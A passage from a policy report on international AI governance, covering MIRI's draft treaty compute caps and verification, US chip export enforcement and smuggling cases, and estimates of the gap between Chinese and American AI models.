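| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

These limits fit the cluster size. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would take years.

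The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began only at 10^26. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall published weights, but could not train them much further.

### How a fixed cap decays

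A limit on operations doesn't limit ability for long if training methods keep improving. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap C permits what would have taken this many operations at the start:

C × g^t

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3x a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, after two years, developers could train a model with 10^24 operations, within a cap set at that level, that would previously have required 9 × 10^24.

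| Years after the cap starts | What a cap of 10^24 permits, in operations at the starting efficiency | Cap needed to hold ability constant | H100s that match the original 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

The technical body could keep lowering the cap, and the draft lets its director do so immediately in an emergency. But inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. After about two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 did at the start. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's researchers think would be wrong even if it were possible. They conclude that a lasting cap on compute also requires limits on research.

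Efficiency can also improve in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at 3x a year. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

Running a trained model for longer can also make up for less training. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training*, an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might then take only 10^24, which is also MIRI's cap.

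The 3x rate is uncertain, and published estimates range widely. After two years, the cap would permit 2.25 times as much if the rate were 1.5x a year and 100 times as much if it were 10x. A treaty would probably slow the rate too. Researchers measured it while developers were running ever larger experiments, and some inventions help most at large scale. A cap on compute would therefore have some of the same effect as a research ban, though nobody knows how much.

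### Limits on research and researchers

The MIRI draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered facilities, since both would make secret projects harder to detect. The technical body would decide whether to prohibit each kind of research or allow it under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

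Each country would need an agency to explain the limits to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, monitor where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters cite the Moscow centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for keeping track of experts.

Whistleblowers would get unusually strong protection. Confidentiality agreements couldn't bind anyone who reported a violation, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A government that punished a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

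How well whistleblowing would expose a secret project depends on how many people the project needs. Suppose each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 people then has a 1 − 0.99^500 chance of exposure that year, or over 99 per cent. With ten people, the chance is under 10 per cent.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work. That is few enough people to monitor, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The estimate also leaves out AI systems. Anthropic says these already do much of the work inside its network, so a secret project in a few years might need far fewer people.

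### What inspectors could verify

Ansari rates hardware mechanisms as anything from currently deployable to speculative. These mechanisms cover much of what the draft says about chips and training, but they can't detect research ideas.

| What inspectors want to know | Possible checks | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the large clusters are | Sales records, satellites, power use | Power monitoring works for rough detection | Small clusters look ordinary |
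| Whether chips are training a model | Software that classifies workloads | Deployable where operators cooperate | Operators may disguise the work |
| How many operations a run used | Meters built into the chips | Needs research and development | Existing counters are easy to tamper with |
| Which training methods a run used | Inspectors read the code and data first | Outside the hardware ratings | The operator may run different code |
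| Whether anyone does banned research | Interviews, job records, whistleblowers | Outside the hardware ratings | A small team leaves few traces |

MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty with fewer than 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. The draft's treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but its timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

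Chips that are already missing are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. If 10,000 of them were kept hidden and used together, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap, in about four months. In one building they would draw at least 7 megawatts and risk discovery. Spread across many sites, they would be harder to find but also harder to use for a single run. The draft therefore restricts research into training across scattered sites, which could reduce that difficulty.

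Once inspectors have found a data center, they must work out what it is doing. They can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Inspectors could insist on slow cables between chips, a cruder method that may work better for now, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off.

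Meters inside the chips would let inspectors count operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if this took only five and a half years, efficiency gains of 3x a year would by then multiply what a fixed cap permits by about 420.

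The draft's rules for surprise inspections have a more basic flaw. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. Since the United States and China would be the council's only members at first, either could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep watching each other under the MIRI draft, but they can already do that without a treaty.

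### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would keep to a voluntary halt. Armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities that a halt would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

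*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States and China already deter each other. If either tried to use AI to dominate its rival, the rival could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb the data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because both would be destroyed.

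One proposal combines deterrence with three controls meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard model weights, and safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. These layered controls do not limit how much training anyone can do, so the proposal would slow development only if a government held back for fear of sabotage.

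Deterrence of this kind needs no inspectors, but each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Satellites can spot a giant data center but not a better algorithm. Security controls can also undermine deterrence, because a laboratory that keeps foreign spies from its weights also keeps them from learning that its project is harmless. A mistaken attack could then start the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent. Later in 2025, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher) examined this arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage", including how to make it more stable and what agreements might help.

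The two designs overlap. As a last resort, the MIRI draft permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against anyone building superintelligence, including a country outside the agreement. Unlike the other design, it first offers a common definition of the forbidden activity and a way to settle disputes. Gomes's proposal to build safeguards into the chips that run open-weight models also combines controls on more than one input, but it concerns how people use finished models and would do little to slow the development of the most advanced ones.

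### Objections to the MIRI draft

The drafters concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would drain talent and money from the field even if inspectors missed some violations. Inspectors might also find unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve. Their reply is convincing for companies, which need customers and staff, but much less so for a government laboratory whose employees believe they are serving their country.

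China reportedly requires leading AI researchers to get approval to travel, which makes verification even harder. The draft treaty would require China to let American officials question these researchers and to let those who reported a violation leave the country. The United States, which restricts what Americans may tell Chinese engineers about chipmaking, would have to admit Chinese officials to American laboratories.

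Restrictions on research also limit free inquiry. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea and say they would keep them as narrow as possible. But they consider them unavoidable because AI could keep improving through better algorithms even if a treaty limited compute.

The United States has tried something similar for nuclear weapons. Under a 1946 law, information about making them is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. Defining what is forbidden would be harder in AI. A method that trains a medical model on less data might work just as well for a general one, and thousands of companies have ordinary reasons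 to look for such methods.

The draft would also concentrate power in the Executive Council. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still face military action if it resumed forbidden work.

MIRI's researchers answer that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also suggest narrow legal powers and more openness to protect against abuse. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being possible and fairly close. For anyone who doubts that, the draft offers little in return for replacing many competing developers with two governments.

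### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The drafters admit that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, so they outline a gradual path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems, and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate actual limits only after that.

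The United States and China have taken a few of the early steps. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

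President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI. The details of the incident channel had still not been settled that day, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

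None of this limits chips, training or research. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in a speech the same day, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation but has also promoted open-source AI for developing countries, which would be hard to combine with a ban on publishing new methods. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting advanced chip sales to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips among the unresolved disputes and reports that the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

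Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a halt. Paul Triolo, a China specialist in the same report, says even the incident channel would first require both governments to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then to agree on which ones to share.

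## Enforcement costs and single points of failure

Any treaty on AI would need inspectors, and the United States is short of them even for its existing export controls. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS enforces the American controls on chips, chipmaking equipment, foreign data centers and engineers, so a staff shortage there weakens all of these controls at once.

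### BIS's budget and staff

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The agency-wide figures come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the others from Kessler's testimony. Congress may not grant the full request. Axios (2025) reported that the administration wanted $303 million for BIS in 2026, $68 million more than the agency got.

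An agency head asking for money has a reason to stress the shortage, but findings from GAO, Congress's audit office, also suggest there is one. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose only from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and a new office for communications technology. It also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to judge whether 669 enforcement positions would be too few or too many.

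The value of the chips these officials oversee is also hard to establish, because the country that pays for a chip often isn't the one that receives it. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, according to a minister's statement cited in The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Nvidia's licensed sales to China alone were $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, about twenty times what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

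The workload is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Kessler's request would multiply the enforcement budget by almost as much, but only once. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the growth comes from more powerful chips, which are no harder to inspect than weaker ones.

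The IAEA's €171 million budget for nuclear verification is not much larger than BIS's enforcement budget. However, most governments have agreed to declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors, while BIS has to look for chips whose owners may be hiding them.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Diverted chips are chips that reach China without the licence US rules require. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI computing power in China, and is thirteen times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a country over three years.

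Epoch AI started from indictments and investigative reporting, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end of its range is therefore close to the documented total. Courts have not tested most of those allegations, so the low end is not a proven minimum.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Part of its evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may advertise chips they don't have. The CNAS and Epoch AI medians aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and Epoch AI counts one newer chip as several H100s.

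Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments or sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. But two countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, and not every server contains restricted chips.

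The Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Sellers charged about 50 per cent more than the American price. Nvidia said it had no evidence of any diversion.

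These methods have different weaknesses, and all of them suggest large-scale smuggling, but they don't narrow the total much. A regulator relying on Epoch AI's range would not know whether smuggling accounted for a fifth of China's AI computing power or more than half.

### The main prosecutions

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

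In November 2025, in one of the main cases, the Department of Justice announced charges in Florida against four people over exports of Nvidia chips to China since September 2023. In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the co-founder's indictment was the decisive trigger for a House committee's approval of the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, later that month. An indictment is only an accusation, so the total sum alleged in these cases doesn't show how many chips reached China.

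BIS can also impose fines without a criminal trial. By Kessler's account, its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The biggest recent cases he listed involved other technologies. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over chip-design software. Because one such settlement can make up most of a year's total, the total is a poor measure of how many violations BIS detects.

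Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its prosecutors have brought their own cases under fraud law. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that they charged four companies in July 2026 over false statements to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. By November the case had grown to five people and six companies. It started with an anonymous tip, not a request from the US government.

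### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, Nvidia stopped selling to it, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described this history in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former executive Alice Huang.

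No government has publicly established that Megaspeed's chips went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the chips had left his country, although his officials were still checking. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations they were investigating. They concluded that she had played down her role at Megaspeed, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

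Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips, then either let Chinese companies use them or sent them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites later reports of deals worth $12 billion. Whether the chips were rented out or shipped matters legally because, until November 2026, only shipping them to China clearly needed a licence.

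News reports also linked Alice Huang to Chinese intelligence and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. The US attorney general said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy, and the Chinese government called the claim unfounded.

The investigations have been slow partly because the evidence is in several countries. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said his government had "no visibility beyond our borders", as CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports. Singapore has asked American authorities several times to help it get information from Supermicro and says it has received little. An independent count of the chips in Malaysia might settle more than any of these requests. Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November to count them, but has not said how many chips it owns.

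### Who pays for the controls

Governments pay for inspectors, prosecutors and licensing staff. Companies pay to comply, even if they never sell to a suspicious customer. Both also lose things that don't appear in enforcement budgets, such as sales, recruits and the goodwill of allies.

Compliance costs often fall on ordinary trade. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that foundries now have to obtain proof of performance for all logic chips made with 16-nanometre technology or better, including chips that have nothing to do with AI. CSIS also expected the Diffusion Rule to lead companies to apply for licences before they had finished negotiating sales, in order to claim part of a country's quota. This would have made BIS's records less accurate.

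Few of these costs have published figures, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Control on | Government enforcement | Company compliance | Sales, recruitment and goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, because goods pass through several countries | Moderate to high: checks on customers and their owners | High: lost sales, resentment among allies |
| Model weights | Low for a rule on paper, high if officials audit laboratories | High: secure buildings, slower research | Low for better security, high if foreign users lose access |
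| Data | Moderate, because files cross borders unseen | Moderate: reviews of datasets and contracts | Low for language models, higher for medical research |
| People | Moderate: licences and background checks | Moderate: vetting and monitoring staff | High: researchers may choose another employer or country |
| Does the cost rise with each added control? | Yes, but less if the same officials can check both | Yes, but less if one customer check satisfies both rules | Not always |

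Most costs rise as controls are added, with lost sales the main exception. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a new rule on model weights could hardly reduce its sales there. Anthropic could still lose foreign customers under the same rule, as it did when its two newest models were shut down in June 2026. Each new control may also further reduce allied goodwill, because it gives another government something to object to. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so further limits on equipment would be costly for the Netherlands as well as for China.

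### What several controls depend on

BIS is the clearest shared dependency among the American controls. It also investigates imports for the president's tariffs and polices Chinese software in cars. If a crisis elsewhere takes up its staff, enforcement could slip on chips, rented computing and foreign engineers at the same time.

Many of the controls rely on the same information about who owns a company. Chip sellers, data centers and foundries all have to find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. If the ownership record is false, all three may approve the same buyer. Comparing that record with bank or tax records would make their checks more independent, though foreign governments hold most of those records.

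Chip controls are possible because there are few suppliers, but this also makes the controls dependent on a few companies and governments. American Action Forum cites figures showing that Nvidia's chips provided 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google's and Amazon's another 29 per cent. Investigators needed Nvidia's sales records to look into Megaspeed. Nvidia also lobbies on the rules it has to follow, and in 2025 it led a successful campaign to keep another chip bill out of the annual defence law.

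Allied governments control much of the equipment needed to make chips, but most have weaker legal powers than Washington, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. They can restrict listed goods, but they generally can't extend their controls to foreign products made with their technology, and the EU has no counterpart to the US list of restricted companies. The main international agreement on such exports requires consensus among members that include Russia, and adding an item can take three years. Still, the Netherlands and Japan have used national laws to restrict chipmaking equipment, so CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity matter as well as legal powers.

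A political decision can suspend several controls at once, as when the Trump administration chose not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

| Case | Largest cost | What could disable several controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regime | Inspections and limits on civilian trade | The inspected state expelling inspectors, or a war |
| US chip and rental controls | Lost sales and customer checks | BIS, ownership records, a decision in Washington |
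| Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Compliance abroad and allied goodwill | The same, plus a wrongly approved data-center operator |
| US-persons rule | Lost service work | Engineers who change citizenship |
| Order to Anthropic | Lost access, including for Americans | A new letter from the Commerce Secretary |
| Laboratory security | Slower research | One insider with wide access |
| China's controls | Fewer recruits and foreign partners | Founders and staff leaving early |
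| MIRI's draft treaty | Lost research and AI development | An American or Chinese veto |

A control regime is more fragile when its parts depend on the same office, record or permission. Having more parts doesn't always make it more fragile. The nuclear regime has many parts and has survived several failures, while the order to Anthropic was a single measure that one official could reverse.

### More inspectors or a new control

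A government with limited money should spend it where it most reduces the target's chance of success. As an invented example, suppose the target has a 0.5 chance of smuggling enough chips and a 0.2 chance of stealing a model. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6.

The government has $20 million to spend. More inspectors would cut the chance of smuggling to 0.4 and the overall chance from 0.60 to 0.52. A new security programme for model weights would halve the chance of theft but cut the overall chance only to 0.55. The inspectors are the better choice because they cost $2.5 million for each percentage point of protection, compared with $4 million for the programme.

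This changes as the easiest cases run out. If a second $20 million for inspectors cut the chance of smuggling only from 0.4 to 0.35, each further point would cost about $5 million. The security programme would now cost about $3.3 million per point, so the government should start it.

BIS is probably still at the first stage. It has 25 enforcement officials abroad and leads it can't follow, so the next few officers should be unusually productive. More staff would help less where the obstacle is another country's law, as in the Megaspeed investigation, and wouldn't help where the government has decided not to enforce a control.

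### Tracking chips and rewarding informants

Technology could make each inspection cheaper. If chips reported their location, officials could visit sites where chips had moved or stopped reporting, instead of choosing sites with little information. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

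The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness. The Senate later put the bill into its version of the annual defence law, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had not endorsed the three bills.

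Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the final defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but both chambers still have to vote and the president has to sign.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Days before the December decision, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American audits. This weakens the group's argument, but it doesn't show that the software works against an owner who wants to defeat it. Location data also can't reveal who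 is renting a chip. If BIS relied on Nvidia's software, it would depend even more on a company that profits from selling the chips.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine as large as Cadence's, the reward would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. The fines would also pay for the programme, so it should cost taxpayers little. The Singapore case suggests that tips can be valuable. But the bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days, which would add work for an agency that already can't follow all its leads.

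## Measuring what each control achieved

To choose between more inspectors and a new control, a government needs to know how much delay each would cause. Several organisations publish estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. But a gap of seven months could come from chip controls, from American companies' larger budgets, or from the lead they already had in 2022. Even if controls caused the whole gap, its size wouldn't show which control contributed most.

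### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and dates each model by its public release. On that index, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 through December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the two comparisons aren't interchangeable.

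The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI scores ability on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's.

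The only gap between open-weight and closed models that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published is for hacking ability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its finding that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That result comes from 70 narrow tasks, and the gap is somewhat longer when models have to attack a whole simulated network. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a similar figure from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

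| Estimate | Models compared | Ability tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | General | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Five fields, including hacking | 8 |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed | Hacking, narrow tasks | 4 to 7 |
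| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed | Length of task completed | 4.4 |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private programming test V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

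The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a government body, has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's figures show a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant one. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its estimate of the gap in months depends on giving five fields equal weight, and V4 Pro is weak in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning.

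Some analysts report percentages, which make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Bloomberg figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of tests. When the best models get most questions right, their scores bunch together even if they differ a lot on harder work, so a percentage of this kind can't be converted into months.

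Even on one index, a gap measured in months can differ from the time implied by the gap in points. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models have recently made a large jump. The open-weight models would then have reached the frontier's level of four months ago, but would need more than four months to reach today's level unless they jump too.

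Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, based on the writer's personal estimate.

### Scores that depend on the leader

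Distillation can raise a trailing company's test scores without giving it the ability to make the next advance on its own. A company that trains on Claude's answers may do well on tasks like those it collected answers for and worse on others.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may be an example. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and came third on the Artificial Analysis index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concluded that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine.

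A week after the release, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models on tests of hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The models also tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

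The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treated K3's weak hacking results as support for American accusations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Moonshot putting less effort into K3's hacking ability could also explain them. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would need new tasks in many fields, including some for which Moonshot could not have collected answers from Anthropic's models.

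Analysts disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the American lead. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's answers help a new model start to reason, but thinks distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of distillation changes from month to month. For example, Claude was an unusually good teacher model for agentic work early in 2026, but that advantage was likely to fade as other models caught up.

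### The gap without the controls

The effect of a control is the difference between the actual gap and the gap that would exist in the same month without the control. Researchers have to estimate the second gap, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts a sixteenfold American advantage in computing power beside a lead of about six months, and it is tempting to treat the lead as the result of the chip controls. IFP's estimate shows why this is wrong. From past trends in how ability grows with compute, IFP calculated that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, before distillation cuts it in half. But American companies would have had more compute even with no controls, because they have more money to spend. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, an advantage of r times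 gives

lead in months = 13 × log(r) / log(16)

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute advantage would have been fourfold without controls. Compute would then have produced a lead of 6.5 months, and the controls would account for the other 6.5. If the advantage would have been eightfold, the controls would account for only about three months.

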